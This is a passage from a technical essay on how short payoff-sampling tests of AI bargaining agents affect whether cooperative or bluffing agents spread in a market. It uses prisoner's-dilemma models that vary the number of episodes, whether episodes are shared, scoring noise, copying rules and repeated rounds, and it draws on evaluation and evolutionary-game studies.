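- The shared opponent defects, the cooperating candidate's own opponent cooperates and the defecting candidate's own opponent defects. The cooperating candidate wins by 3 points to 2. This has chance p(1 − p)².
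- The shared opponent and the cooperating candidate's own opponent both cooperate, and the defecting candidate's own opponent defects. The candidates tie at 6 points. This has chance p²(1 − p).

Even if the cooperator won every tie, its chance of selection would be p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p). This is the same as with a single fresh episode, so cooperation dies out. When cooperators are rare, a shared episode gives them no extra chance of winning. They can spread only if each candidate has at least two fresh episodes and one good meeting outweighs the losses in the others.

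### Why evaluators recommend shared episodes

Statisticians call a test on shared episodes a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains it with two students who score 50% and 60%. The gap is better evidence of a difference in ability if they sat the same exam, because on different exams the second student may have had easier questions. Wang concludes that evaluators should generally use paired comparisons, since they make a test more sensitive without requiring more testing.

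The advice matters most where trials are expensive. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials on real hardware. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes one way to use such trials well. The researchers set up a starting position, ran every candidate from it in random order, then moved to the next position. The operator did not know which candidate was running.

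Comparing policies on the same random seeds can make a difference between them easier to detect. A seed fixes the random events in a run, so two runs with the same seed face the same luck. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households, using 22 seeds for each. The basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for the reduction, while treating the same runs as unrelated gave an interval that included zero.

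Official guidance is less specific. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It recommends constant prompts and settings for some purposes but not others, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also recommends test conditions that resemble real use. Shared opponents can meet that recommendation, because each candidate still faces a random draw from the market.

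The benefit comes from the variance of the difference between two scores, A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

With the textbook payoffs, a cooperating candidate scores 0 or 3 points in an episode, with variance 9p(1 − p). A defecting candidate scores 1 or 5, with variance 16p(1 − p). With fresh episodes the covariance is zero, so the difference between the two scores has variance 25p(1 − p). With shared episodes, both scores are high against a cooperator and low against a defector. Their covariance is 12p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference is only p(1 − p). A developer would therefore need 25 times as many fresh episodes as shared ones to measure the defector's lead with the same precision.

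Sharing episodes also removes the only restraint on careful testing, which was the large number of fresh episodes a company needed to identify the higher-scoring agent. One shared episode per candidate identifies the defector every time, with half as many episodes as testing each candidate on two fresh ones. If every company did this, they would all lose what they gained from meeting cooperators, just as they do when everyone tests thoroughly. The evaluators' advice is still sound for finding the higher-scoring candidate, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the defector.

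Shared luck can affect training as well as the final choice. Some training methods run several attempts at one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) gave all the attempts in a group the same tool failures or grading errors. Sakib calls the fraction of score variance that comes from such events the luck share, λ. Sharing the events multiplies the variance of the difference between two attempts' scores by 1 − λ. With shared tool failures, a small tool-using agent finished training with a success rate 5.1 percentage points higher on average, although the method missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed. If the task were a one-shot bargain and all the attempts met the same opponent, every attempt that bluffed would outscore every attempt that dealt openly.

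Pairing has limits, and some of them would allow cooperators to be selected again. Sharma notes that pairing makes comparisons less precise when two candidates' scores tend to move in opposite directions. That cannot happen in the one-shot dilemma, because the opponent's action does not depend on the candidate. Sakib points out that pairing cannot align randomness outside the trainer's control. Another company's agent may deal openly in one conversation and bluff in the next, even if both begin in the same way. If every opponent chose its action at random in each episode, with the same chance of cooperating, sharing opponents would have the same effect as drawing fresh ones.

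### More candidates

Suppose a developer tests c cooperating candidates and d defecting candidates once each, all with fresh episodes. The cooperating candidates can be exact copies of one agent, because only the number of draws matters. For a cooperator to win, two things must happen:

- At least one cooperating candidate meets a cooperator and scores 1, which has chance 1 − (1 − p)^c.
- Every defecting candidate meets a defector and scores 0, which has chance (1 − p)^d.

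The draws are independent, so

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^c)(1 − p)^d.

To find where the market settles, write q for 1 − p, the share of defectors, and divide by p:

w(p)/p = q^d (1 + q + … + q^(c−1)).

Cooperators gain share when this ratio is above 1 and lose share when it is below 1. The ratio starts at c when cooperators are very rare and falls steadily as they become more common. If c is 1, the ratio is below 1 whenever there are any cooperators, so they die out. If c is 2 or more, cooperators spread when rare and settle at the one mix where the ratio equals 1. With two candidates of each kind, that mix solves q² + q³ = 1, which gives q = 0.755 and a cooperating share of 24.5%.

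| Cooperating candidates | Defecting candidates | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 6% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 100 | 3% |

The number of defecting candidates affects how many cooperators survive, but not whether any do. When cooperators are very rare, even ten defecting candidates will usually all meet defectors, so a second cooperating candidate nearly doubles the cooperators' chance of winning. As cooperators become more common, at least one of the ten defecting candidates is more likely to meet a cooperator and win.

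Testing two copies of a cooperator once each favours cooperation more than testing one copy twice. With one copy, the developer averages the two scores, so a bad meeting can cancel a good one, and cooperators can spread from a small start only if l is below 1. With two copies, the developer uses only the better score, so cooperation survives however much a lone cooperator loses.

Adding cooperating candidates can make a cooperator the more likely choice in a single selection. In a market with 20% cooperators, a developer who tests ten cooperating candidates and one defecting candidate picks a cooperator 71% of the time. The defecting candidate is still more likely to win than any one of the ten, but it usually loses because it has to beat all of them.

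Osborne and Rubinstein found a similar effect in a different game, where they repeated one action K times. Each copy pays 1 against any of the copies and 4 against the remaining action. The remaining action pays 3 against a copy and 2 against itself. It therefore wins only if all K copies meet opponents who also use a copy, so its share p satisfies

p = (1 − p)^K.

The solution is 50% with one copy, 38% with two and about 16% with ten, and it approaches zero as K grows. In the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, half the players use the remaining action whatever K is, because copying an action does not change its payoff. Repetition has less effect in the prisoner's dilemma. A single defecting candidate wins whenever it meets a cooperator, however many cooperating candidates a developer tests, so the cooperators' share cannot exceed 50%.

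The effect matters for procedures that save many similar checkpoints, but more candidates do not always preserve cooperation. Suppose a developer gives 50 cooperating and 50 defecting checkpoints five fresh episodes each, with the textbook payoffs. As in the test with four episodes, a cooperating checkpoint must meet at least two cooperators to win. By the time cooperators are common enough for one of the 50 to do so, at least one defecting checkpoint has usually met a cooperator too, so cooperators die out from every starting mix.

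With shared episodes, the number of candidates makes no difference, because any defecting candidate outscores all the cooperating ones. Comparing more candidates does, however, create more chances of finding a false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. In real data from six models and 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only 3 did after correction for the number of comparisons.

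He recommends first testing whether the models differ at all and then comparing pairs with a correction. A developer who followed this advice with one fresh episode per candidate would rarely find a clear winner. The developer might then run more tests, which would favour defection. But a developer who has to deploy something may still choose the top scorer, and then the formula for w(p) applies unchanged.

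### Noisy scores

So far, a candidate's score has depended only on the actions in each episode. Real scores also vary between identical runs. To represent this, we add an independent, normally distributed error to every episode's score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (2 points on the textbook scale).

Consider a market of defectors only, with l = 0.5. Apart from the errors, a cooperating candidate averages −0.5 and a defecting one averages 0. Over k episodes, the error in each candidate's average has variance 1/k, so the error in the difference has standard deviation √(2/k). The cooperating candidate wins if that error is large enough to overcome a deficit of 0.5, which has chance

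Φ(−0.5√(k/2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. This is 36% for one episode, 13% for ten and 0.02% for a hundred.

With one episode and g = 1, the lone defector's gain in the textbook payoffs, weighting the four possible pairs of opponents by their probabilities gives w(p) ≈ 0.36 + 0.08p − 0.20p². The market settles where w(p) = p, at about 36%.

| Fresh episodes per candidate | Chance of selecting a cooperator in a market of defectors, with noise | Stable share of cooperators, without noise | Stable share of cooperators, with noise |
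|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0% | 36% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% | 31% |
| 4 | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0% | 0.02% |

Without noise, two episodes sustain cooperation while one or four do not. With this much noise, the share of cooperators falls as the number of episodes rises.

Scoring noise and a lucky draw of opponents can both let the lower-scoring type of candidate win. A cooperating candidate can have a lucky draw only if the market already contains cooperators, but scoring noise can introduce cooperators into a market that has only defectors. With noise, such a market is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

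Noise also helps any weak candidate. For example, a faulty agent might lose 0.5 in every negotiation because it quotes the wrong delivery cost. In a market of defectors, it would win a noisy one-episode test 36% of the time, the same as the cooperator. Without noise it would never win, because it scores −0.5 against every opponent and a defecting candidate never scores below 0. By contrast, a lucky draw of opponent helps the cooperator because cooperating with a cooperator scores higher than defecting against a defector.

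Some economic models treat mistakes as random errors that depend only on average payoffs. In Robert Rosenthal's model, which Osborne and Rubinstein discuss, the difference between the probabilities of two actions is θ times the difference between their average payoffs. A lower θ means more mistakes. With θ = 1, g = 1 and l = 0.5, cooperators make up 20% of the population. No one in that model samples opponents, so this cooperation doesn't come from lucky samples.

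Sharing episodes removes the luck in which episodes each candidate draws, but not independent scoring noise. The table gives the stable share of cooperators with two episodes per candidate and the same payoffs.

| | Exact scores | Noise with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes | 26% | 31% |
| Shared episodes | 0% | 27% |

A developer can reduce the noise by running each candidate several times against the same opponent and averaging the results. With fresh episodes, this lowers the share of cooperators in the market from 31% towards 26%, because each candidate still meets only two opponents. With shared episodes, the share falls from 27% towards zero. Cooperators therefore disappear only if the developer controls for both the noise in the scores and the luck of which opponents each candidate meets.

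Wang similarly separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. He measured both across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On a coding test of 164 questions, pairing reduced the smallest reliable difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to 8, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. All his data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the balance between the two kinds of noise could differ in bargaining. But if the balance is similar, using shared opponents alone would leave much of the noise that lets cooperators win.

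The effect of noise depends on its size relative to l. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a one-episode test in a market of defectors picks the cooperator only 0.02% of the time. The cooperators' stable share is still about 1.4%, or 70 times that error rate, because rare cooperators disappear slowly under a one-episode test.

Some scoring errors can also be shared. Sakib considers eight correct attempts at a task and a grader that wrongly fails a correct attempt 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the eight grades are not all the same 57% of the time. If one error applies to the whole group, the grades never differ. The same could happen in a bargaining test if the noise came from outside the agents, such as from a changing estimate of what a desk is worth. Using one estimate for both candidates would cancel the error, and the defector would again win every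 shared test.

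## Where do the test opponents and the candidates come from?

In the sampling model, test opponents come from the market, so every selection affects later tests. Each developer also gets one candidate of each kind, however rare that kind has become. Real tests often differ on both points.

### Opponents that selection does not change

Suppose developers test their agents on human customers, or on a fixed pool of simulated ones, and a share b of these opponents cooperate. Each candidate still gets its own fresh draw. The chance of selecting a cooperator is then w(b), the same function as before with the constant b in place of p, and

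rate of change of p = w(b) − p.

The share of cooperators among newly selected agents is the same every month. The market approaches that share as developers replace their old agents, and after three rounds of replacement only 5% of the original gap remains. The agents that win have no effect on the next test, so there is no equilibrium to work out.

With one episode per candidate, w(b) = b(1 − b). If half of the customers cooperate, a quarter of the selected agents do too, and that share never changes. The table compares this case with a market where agents are tested on each other, using the textbook payoffs and a coin flip for ties.

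| Fresh episodes per candidate | Cooperators selected, fixed opponents, half of them cooperative | Stable share of cooperators, opponents from the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 13% | 0% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |

With fixed opponents, cooperators never disappear, because the supply of cooperative opponents never runs out. But a more cooperative pool does not always help them. If every opponent in the pool cooperates, both candidates meet the same kind of opponent and the defector wins every test. The defector also wins every test if every opponent defects, or if the developer runs each candidate against the whole pool, so that both face the same episodes.

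Even a few fixed opponents can sustain some cooperation. Suppose each candidate gets one episode, and one opponent in ten is a person while the rest are agents from the market. If half of the people cooperate and a share p of the agents do, a candidate meets a cooperator with probability x = 0.05 + 0.9p, and the market settles where x(1 − x) = p. About 15% of agents then cooperate, compared with none if all the opponents come from the market.

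People are fixed opponents only if they don't react to the agents they meet. Customers who have dealt with many bluffers may stop dealing openly. The share b would then fall as bluffers spread, and selection would again affect later tests, though perhaps more slowly than in a market of agents.

### Candidates that play copies of themselves

A developer without outside opponents could let each candidate negotiate with a copy of itself. Two cooperators score 1 each and two defectors score 0 each, so the cooperator wins every test, whatever g, l and k are. If all developers did this, cooperators would take over the market.

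This self-play test measures how well a policy does when everyone uses it, which can differ from how well it does in the market. In a market of bluffers, the open furniture agent would win the self-play test by 3 points to 1, then average 0 points after deployment. Once open agents had filled the market, a company that tested against market opponents would select a bluffer and earn 5 points per deal.

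### A small chance of meeting a copy

Biologists use a model that falls between self-play and random matching to study cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, Iyer and Killingback (2020) let each individual meet its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. They argue that many explanations of cooperation, including kinship and life in local groups, work by making similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance.

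In a test of AI agents, r could be the share of episodes in which a copy of the candidate plays the other side. With one episode per candidate, the cooperating candidate meets a cooperator with chance r + (1 − r)p. The defecting candidate meets a defector with chance 1 − (1 − r)p. As before, the cooperator wins only if both things happen, so

w(p) = [r + (1 − r)p][1 − (1 − r)p].

Setting this equal to p gives

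(1 − r)²p² + [1 − (1 − r)²]p − r = 0.

For r = 0.1, this is 0.81p² + 0.19p − 0.1 = 0, and the positive solution is p = 0.25. One self-play episode in ten therefore raises the stable share of cooperators from zero to about 25%.

| Chance r of meeting a copy | Stable share of cooperators, one episode each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 100% |

Even a small r has a large effect because universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. In a market with no cooperators, a cooperating candidate still meets its copy with chance r, and then it wins because the defecting candidate scores 0. Rare cooperators disappear so slowly under one-episode tests that this small inflow supports a much larger share of cooperators.

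Many episodes give a different answer, because the averages decide the test. A cooperator's average minus a defector's average is

r − (1 − r)[gp + l(1 − p)].

A lone cooperator in a market of defectors has p close to zero, so its average is higher only if r > (1 − r)l, or

r > l/(1 + l).

With l = 0.5, the cooperator's average is positive only if r is above 1/3. With r = 0.1, the average would be 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35, so a long test would reject the cooperator, but a short test sometimes would not. In a market of defectors, the cooperating candidate wins 10% of one-episode tests, 19% of two-episode tests and 5% of four-episode tests.

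The condition for many episodes is a version of Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when helping relatives will spread. In Iyer and Killingback's donation game, a cooperator loses c so that its partner gains b, and the condition becomes r > c/b. With the textbook payoffs, g is larger than l, so cooperators can enter the market if r is above 1/3 but displace all the defectors only if r is above 1/2. At r = 0.4, a market whose developers used very long tests would settle at about one-third cooperators.

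Iyer and Killingback also show that, when growth depends on average payoffs, assortment is equivalent to random matching in a game with adjusted payoffs. With r = 0.1 and the textbook payoffs, a lone cooperator in the adjusted game gets −0.35 and a lone defector gets 1.8, while mutual cooperation still gives 1 and mutual defection 0, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When developers test each candidate once, cooperation dies out in the adjusted game but settles at 25% in the original game with assortment. The equivalence fails for short tests because their results depend on individual meetings as well as averages.

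### Choosing whom to meet

Biologists distinguish structural assortment, which arises because similar individuals are in the same place, from selective assortment, which arises because individuals choose their partners. A constant r is the standard model of structural assortment. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) describes both kinds and models selective assortment with a player who sees the strategies of a few potential partners and picks one that shares its own strategy, if there is one.

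Cooperators gain less from selective assortment when they are rare, because each must find another cooperator before it can choose one. Universal defection therefore remains stable if growth depends on average payoffs, no matter how many potential partners each player sees.

A one-episode test gives a different result here too. Suppose each candidate sees two potential partners. The cooperating candidate meets a cooperator with chance 1 − (1 − p)², and the defecting candidate meets a defector with chance 1 − p². When cooperators are rare, the product of these chances is about 2p, so the cooperators' share doubles when it would otherwise stay almost constant. The market settles at about 55% cooperators.

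Defectors, however, have no reason to prefer each other as partners. If the defecting candidate also looks for a cooperator among its two potential partners, it meets a defector only with probability (1 − p)². The formula is then the same as when a developer tests two candidates of each kind once each, so the stable share of cooperators is again 24.5%. Either way, agents need to recognise a cooperator before the negotiation starts, and defectors have a strong incentive to look like cooperators.

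### Copying policies already in use

So far, every developer has had a cooperating candidate to test. Suppose instead that a developer picks one other policy in use at random and tests both that policy and its own on k fresh episodes each. If the other policy scores higher, the developer copies it.

A test can change the mix only if it compares a cooperator with a defector. Let A be the chance that the cooperator scores higher in such a test, and B the chance that the defector does.

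- A developer with a defector looks at a cooperator with chance (1 − p)p and switches with chance A.
- A developer with a cooperator looks at a defector with chance p(1 − p) and switches with chance B.

Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(A − B).

This is negative in every market that contains both kinds. By the swapping argument, the defector always has the better odds in such a test, so B is larger than A. Defection therefore spreads for every k and every tie-breaking rule.

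In the market with 10% cooperators, two episodes per candidate and the textbook payoffs, 15.5% of newly selected agents cooperate when every developer has both candidates, so the cooperators' share grows. When developers copy, 18% of tests compare a cooperator with a defector, and the cooperator wins about 15% of those. In another 1% of tests, both candidates are cooperators. Cooperators therefore make up only 3.8% of newly selected agents, and their share falls.

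A cooperator is equally likely to win a given comparison under either procedure, but developers test cooperators at different rates. In the sampling model they test cooperators as often as defectors, even when cooperators are rare, while under copying they test them in proportion to their numbers. With one episode each, cooperators fall from 50% of the market to 5% in about 4.4 rounds of replacement under copying, compared with 18 in the sampling model.

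The next table combines the two questions. It shows the final share of cooperators when each candidate gets one episode and the market starts with both cooperators and defectors.

| Test opponents | Developers always test both kinds | Developers copy the better of two policies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Random policies from the market | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed pool, half of it cooperative | 25% | 0% |
| A copy with chance 0.1, otherwise a random policy from the market | 25% | 0% |
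| Always a copy | 100% | 100% |

Under copying, a lone cooperator in a market of defectors wins its one episode only if it meets a copy. To spread, it needs to win more than half of its comparisons, so r has to be above 1/2. When developers always test both kinds, any r above zero is enough for it to spread.

Real markets could combine the two procedures. One company might choose between an open and a bluffing preset that a vendor always offers, while another imitates whatever its competitors use. Suppose both kinds are available in a share s of selections, and companies copy competitors in the rest. When cooperators are rare, copying selects almost none of them, so it has the same effect as thorough testing. If one good meeting is enough to win, cooperators can spread only if s is above 1/k. With two episodes and the textbook payoffs, s must therefore be more than half. If s is three-quarters,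 cooperators settle at about 22% of the market, close to the 26% they reach when both kinds are available in every selection.

The two procedures also differ when a policy has disappeared. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2023), in *Strategy sets closed under payoff sampling*, note that under payoff sampling a policy absent from the population can enter if it does well in a test. Under copying it can't, because there is nobody to copy it from. A market made up only of cooperators therefore stays that way under copying, although a single defector would be enough to upset it.

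### Copying in proportion to the difference

Copying whichever policy scored higher can spread the worse of two options. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (a 1996 working paper, published in revised form in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), Schlag asks how people should imitate when they see only one other person's latest result. He looks for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever payoffs the options give.

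Suppose one agent earns $10 on every deal, and another earns nothing on 60% of deals and $50 on the other 40%, for an average of $20. If we compare them on one deal each, the first agent wins 60% of the time. If everyone copies the winner, the first agent takes over, although it earns half as much on average.

Schlag proves that for a rule never to lower expected payoffs, people must switch only to an option they have seen someone else use, and the difference between the chances of switching in each direction must be proportional to the difference in payoffs. He recommends proportional imitation, in which people never copy someone who did worse, and copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to how much better that person did.

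In the example, the largest possible difference is $50, so a $10 advantage leads to a switch with probability 10/50 and a $40 advantage with probability 40/50. A user of the first agent who looks at the second agent will switch with probability 0.4 × 40/50 = 32%. A user of the second agent who looks at the first will switch with probability 0.6 × 10/50 = 12%. The second agent now spreads, even though it still loses most comparisons.

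The prisoner's dilemma does not have this problem, because defection has the higher average and also wins more comparisons, so both ways of copying spread it. Proportional imitation spreads it more slowly, because a small advantage rarely causes a switch. In the market with 10% cooperators, the cooperators' share falls by about 2 percentage points per round of replacement under proportional imitation, compared with 6 points if developers copy the winner of two episodes each.

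In a large population, proportional imitation leads to the replicator dynamics, the standard model of evolution in games. Under these dynamics, a policy's share grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its average payoff and the population's average. For the prisoner's dilemma, this gives

rate of change of p = −σp(1 − p)[gp + l(1 − p)],

where σ is a constant that sets the speed. The expression in square brackets is the defector's average lead. As Sandholm and colleagues point out, people who decide on the basis of single matches can produce these dynamics, so short tests alone do not explain why cooperation can survive under payoff sampling.

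### Copying after few interactions

If the chance of copying is a linear function of the difference in payoffs, the number of partners used to determine each payoff has no effect in a large population. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, explain that having fewer partners makes individual payoffs more variable but leaves their average unchanged. A lucky cooperator is more likely to be copied, an unlucky one is less likely, and the two effects cancel.

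The benefits that two policies receive don't cancel in the comparison if the policies also play each other. Hauert and Miękisz let each individual meet its competitor once and k − 1 random partners. In the donation game, cooperators then decline at a rate proportional to c + b/k instead of c, because a cooperator gives the benefit b to the policy it competes with. If b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators decline four times as fast when k = 1 and 1.75 times as fast when k = 4.

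In some other games, meeting the competitor changes the outcome as well as the speed. In the snowdrift game, for example, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather shovel than stay stuck, but would prefer the other to do it. When shovelling is fairly hard work, random matching keeps cooperators at 40% of the population, but they disappear if one of each player's four partners is its competitor.

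This effect is strongest when a developer runs two candidates against each other. Suppose each candidate plays one episode against the other and one against a fresh opponent. The cooperating candidate scores at most 1 − l in total, and the defecting candidate scores at least 1 + g. The defector therefore wins every time, even if developers always have both candidates to test.

Copying may also respond nonlinearly to payoffs. *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment* (Woelfing and Traulsen, 2009) compares the usual model, where each payoff comes from a representative sample of interactions, with one where it comes from a single interaction. The two models give identical results when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied. Almost any smooth rule is close to a straight line over a small range, so good and bad luck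 again cancel. When selection is strong, the results differ, as does the chance that a new strategy takes over a finite population.

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, study another source of luck. Individuals have different numbers of interactions, so two users of the same strategy can have different payoffs. This raises the "temperature" of selection, meaning that copying depends more on chance and less on payoffs. In a small market, cooperators could occasionally take over by luck. In a large market, chance slows the spread of defection but does not reverse it.

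### Learning from a running total

A developer who remembers earlier tests can also average out luck over time. Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, study players who keep a running total of each action's payoffs. In the best-known version, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. With exact payoffs, g = 1 and l = 0.5, defection's total grows faster than cooperation's by at least 0.5 per unit of time, so the odds of cooperating fall by a factor of at least 148 in ten units.

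Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove that dominated actions still die out when the player observes payoffs with random errors, however large, and at roughly the same rate as without errors. This is because defection's lead grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated error grows more slowly.

With the noise considered earlier, a developer who ran a new one-episode test each time and discarded the old results would keep selecting cooperators about 36% of the time, while one who kept a running total of results would eventually select defectors almost every time. Cooperation under payoff sampling therefore depends on developers discarding old results as well as on short tests.

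The source of the randomness matters too. Bravo and Mertikopoulos contrast their model with earlier models in which shocks such as bad weather change how fast a strategy reproduces. In those models, dominated strategies die out only if the shocks don't vary too much from one strategy to another. An error in observing a payoff affects only what the player learns, and more observations can correct it.

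### New candidates in a population that copies

Most models of copying include mutation, in which an individual occasionally adopts a random strategy instead of copying one. In the one-shot dilemma, mutation does little to increase cooperation. With one episode per candidate, adding one cooperator per hundred replacements keeps the share of cooperators at only about 1% when developers copy, compared with 10% when they always test both kinds.

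New candidates matter far more when partners meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier behaviour. A population of defectors can then give way to a strategy that cooperates with cooperators, but only after someone tries it. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations in which each individual chose one partner per generation and then either copied another individual, usually a more successful one, or adopted a random strategy. With 1,000 individuals and strong selection, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating when fewer than 0.01% of updates were random, and cooperated nearly all the time when 0.5% to 5% were. Above 5%, random strategies arrived too fast for selection to keep up.

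Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, found less cooperation when individuals decided whom to copy by comparing only payoffs from the latest round instead of average payoffs. With a high benefit from cooperation, individuals cooperated 98% of the time when they compared averages and 51% when they compared latest payoffs. A population that always defected resisted an average of 159 new strategies under the first rule and 798 under the second. Luck hides the advantage of cooperative strategies here, whereas in the sampling model it helps cooperators by hiding the defector's advantage. Comparing two or three recent payoffs reduced the effect of luck enough to restore most of the lost cooperation.

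Population-based training belongs with these copying rules. Developers train many AI models in parallel. At intervals, a model with a low score copies the parameters and training settings of one with a higher score, then changes the settings slightly at random. If the models bargained with each other in one-shot deals, defection would spread by copying, and the number of test episodes would affect only how fast it spread.

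Small random changes to the settings, such as how quickly a model learns, may seldom turn a bluffer into an open dealer, so new cooperators could be very rare. Training between the copying steps could also change the models' behaviour, but it too favours bluffing if it rewards each model for its own score. To get results closer to the sampling model, a developer would have to add a newly trained open agent to every comparison, however badly earlier ones had done. If each model bargained only with copies of itself, the same copying procedure would spread cooperation instead.

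## What changes when an episode lasts many rounds?

In the one-shot dilemma, an agent must act before seeing how the other side behaves. Suppose instead that the furniture company's agent sells to the same buyer ten weeks in a row, and one test episode covers all ten sales. The agent can deal openly at first and stop doing so if the buyer bluffs. The buyer's agent can do the same, so each candidate's behaviour affects how its opponent treats it later.

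When an episode lasts many rounds, a developer tests whole strategies, which are rules that give an action for every possible history. *Always-defect* ignores the history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the episode. Over five rounds, a strategy must give an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories of the opponent's play, so there are 2³¹ strategies, more than two billion. Testing a handful is still reasonable, because people seem to converge on a few. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) reports that most subjects chose partly at random but moved over time towards the three above.

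If both players know when the episode ends, repetition does not change the standard prediction that both defect. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) credits John Nash with first pointing out, in private correspondence, that defection in every round is the only equilibrium. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, calls this the Chainstore Paradox.

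### A dilemma of R rounds

Suppose the market and the developer's test contain only two strategies, always-defect and a reciprocator (either tit-for-tat or grim trigger). Their total payoffs over R rounds are as follows.

| | Opponent reciprocates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reciprocates | R | −l |
| Candidate always defects | 1 + g | 0 |

When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator loses l and the defector gains 1 + g, both only in the first round. If R is above 1 + g, always-defect is no longer dominant, because a player facing a reciprocator earns more by reciprocating than by always defecting. With the textbook payoffs (g = 1 and l = 0.5), this requires at least three rounds.

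Let p be the share of reciprocators, and give each candidate one fresh episode with R above 1 + g. The reciprocating candidate wins whenever it meets a reciprocator, because R is more than the other candidate can earn. It loses whenever it meets a defector. Its chance of selection is therefore

w(p) = p,

and every mix reproduces itself. In the one-shot dilemma, the cooperators' share fell because the defector won when both candidates met cooperators. The reciprocator now wins those tests, which is just enough to keep its share constant.

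With two or more episodes, reciprocators can grow from a small start. When almost everyone defects, a reciprocating candidate that meets one reciprocator in k episodes totals R − (k − 1)l, and the defecting candidate usually totals 0. The reciprocators' share therefore grows if

R > (k − 1)l.

With R = 1, this is the one-shot threshold. When episodes are longer, universal defection remains unstable with more trials, because a good meeting raises the payoff in every round, while a bad one lowers it by only l in total. With the textbook payoffs, universal defection is unstable with two episodes of one round each, with up to 20 episodes of ten rounds, and with up to 200 episodes of a hundred rounds.

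The next table shows where a market with both strategies ends up under the textbook payoffs, with a coin deciding ties.

| Rounds per episode | One episode per candidate | Two episodes | Four episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% reciprocators | 26% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 29% | 36% |
| 3 or 4 | Stays where it starts | 71% | 100% |
| 5 to 10 | Stays where it starts | 100% | 100% |

The 71% comes from the case of two episodes of three rounds each. The reciprocating candidate totals −1, 2.5 or 6, depending on whether it meets zero, one or two reciprocators. The defecting candidate totals 0, 2 or 4. The reciprocator wins if it meets two reciprocators, or if it meets one and the defector does not meet two. If each opponent is a reciprocator with probability p, the reciprocating candidate wins with probability w(p) = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − p²), which equals p when p² = 1/2, or p ≈ 0.71.

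Tests with very many episodes compare the policies' true average payoffs. The reciprocator's average is higher if p(R − 1 − g) > (1 − p)l, where p is the share of reciprocators. With ten rounds and the textbook payoffs, p must exceed 1/17, or 5.9%. A market that starts above this threshold moves to full cooperation, and one that starts below it returns to defection. The threshold falls to about 1.7% with 100 test episodes and 0.5% with 22. But in the one-shot dilemma, enough testing removes cooperators whatever their initial share.

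Shared episodes also lose most of their effect. If both candidates play ten rounds against each of the same two opponents, and only one opponent reciprocates, the reciprocating candidate totals 9.5 and the defecting one 2. The reciprocating candidate wins whenever at least one opponent reciprocates, as with fresh episodes. This assumes that the opponents don't remember the first candidate when they meet the second.

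More testing can help cooperation when developers copy the better of two policies in use. With one ten-round episode per candidate, a reciprocator beats a defector with a probability equal to the reciprocators' market share, so reciprocators spread only if they start with more than half of the market. This threshold falls to 29% with two episodes and 16% with four.

### More than one reciprocator

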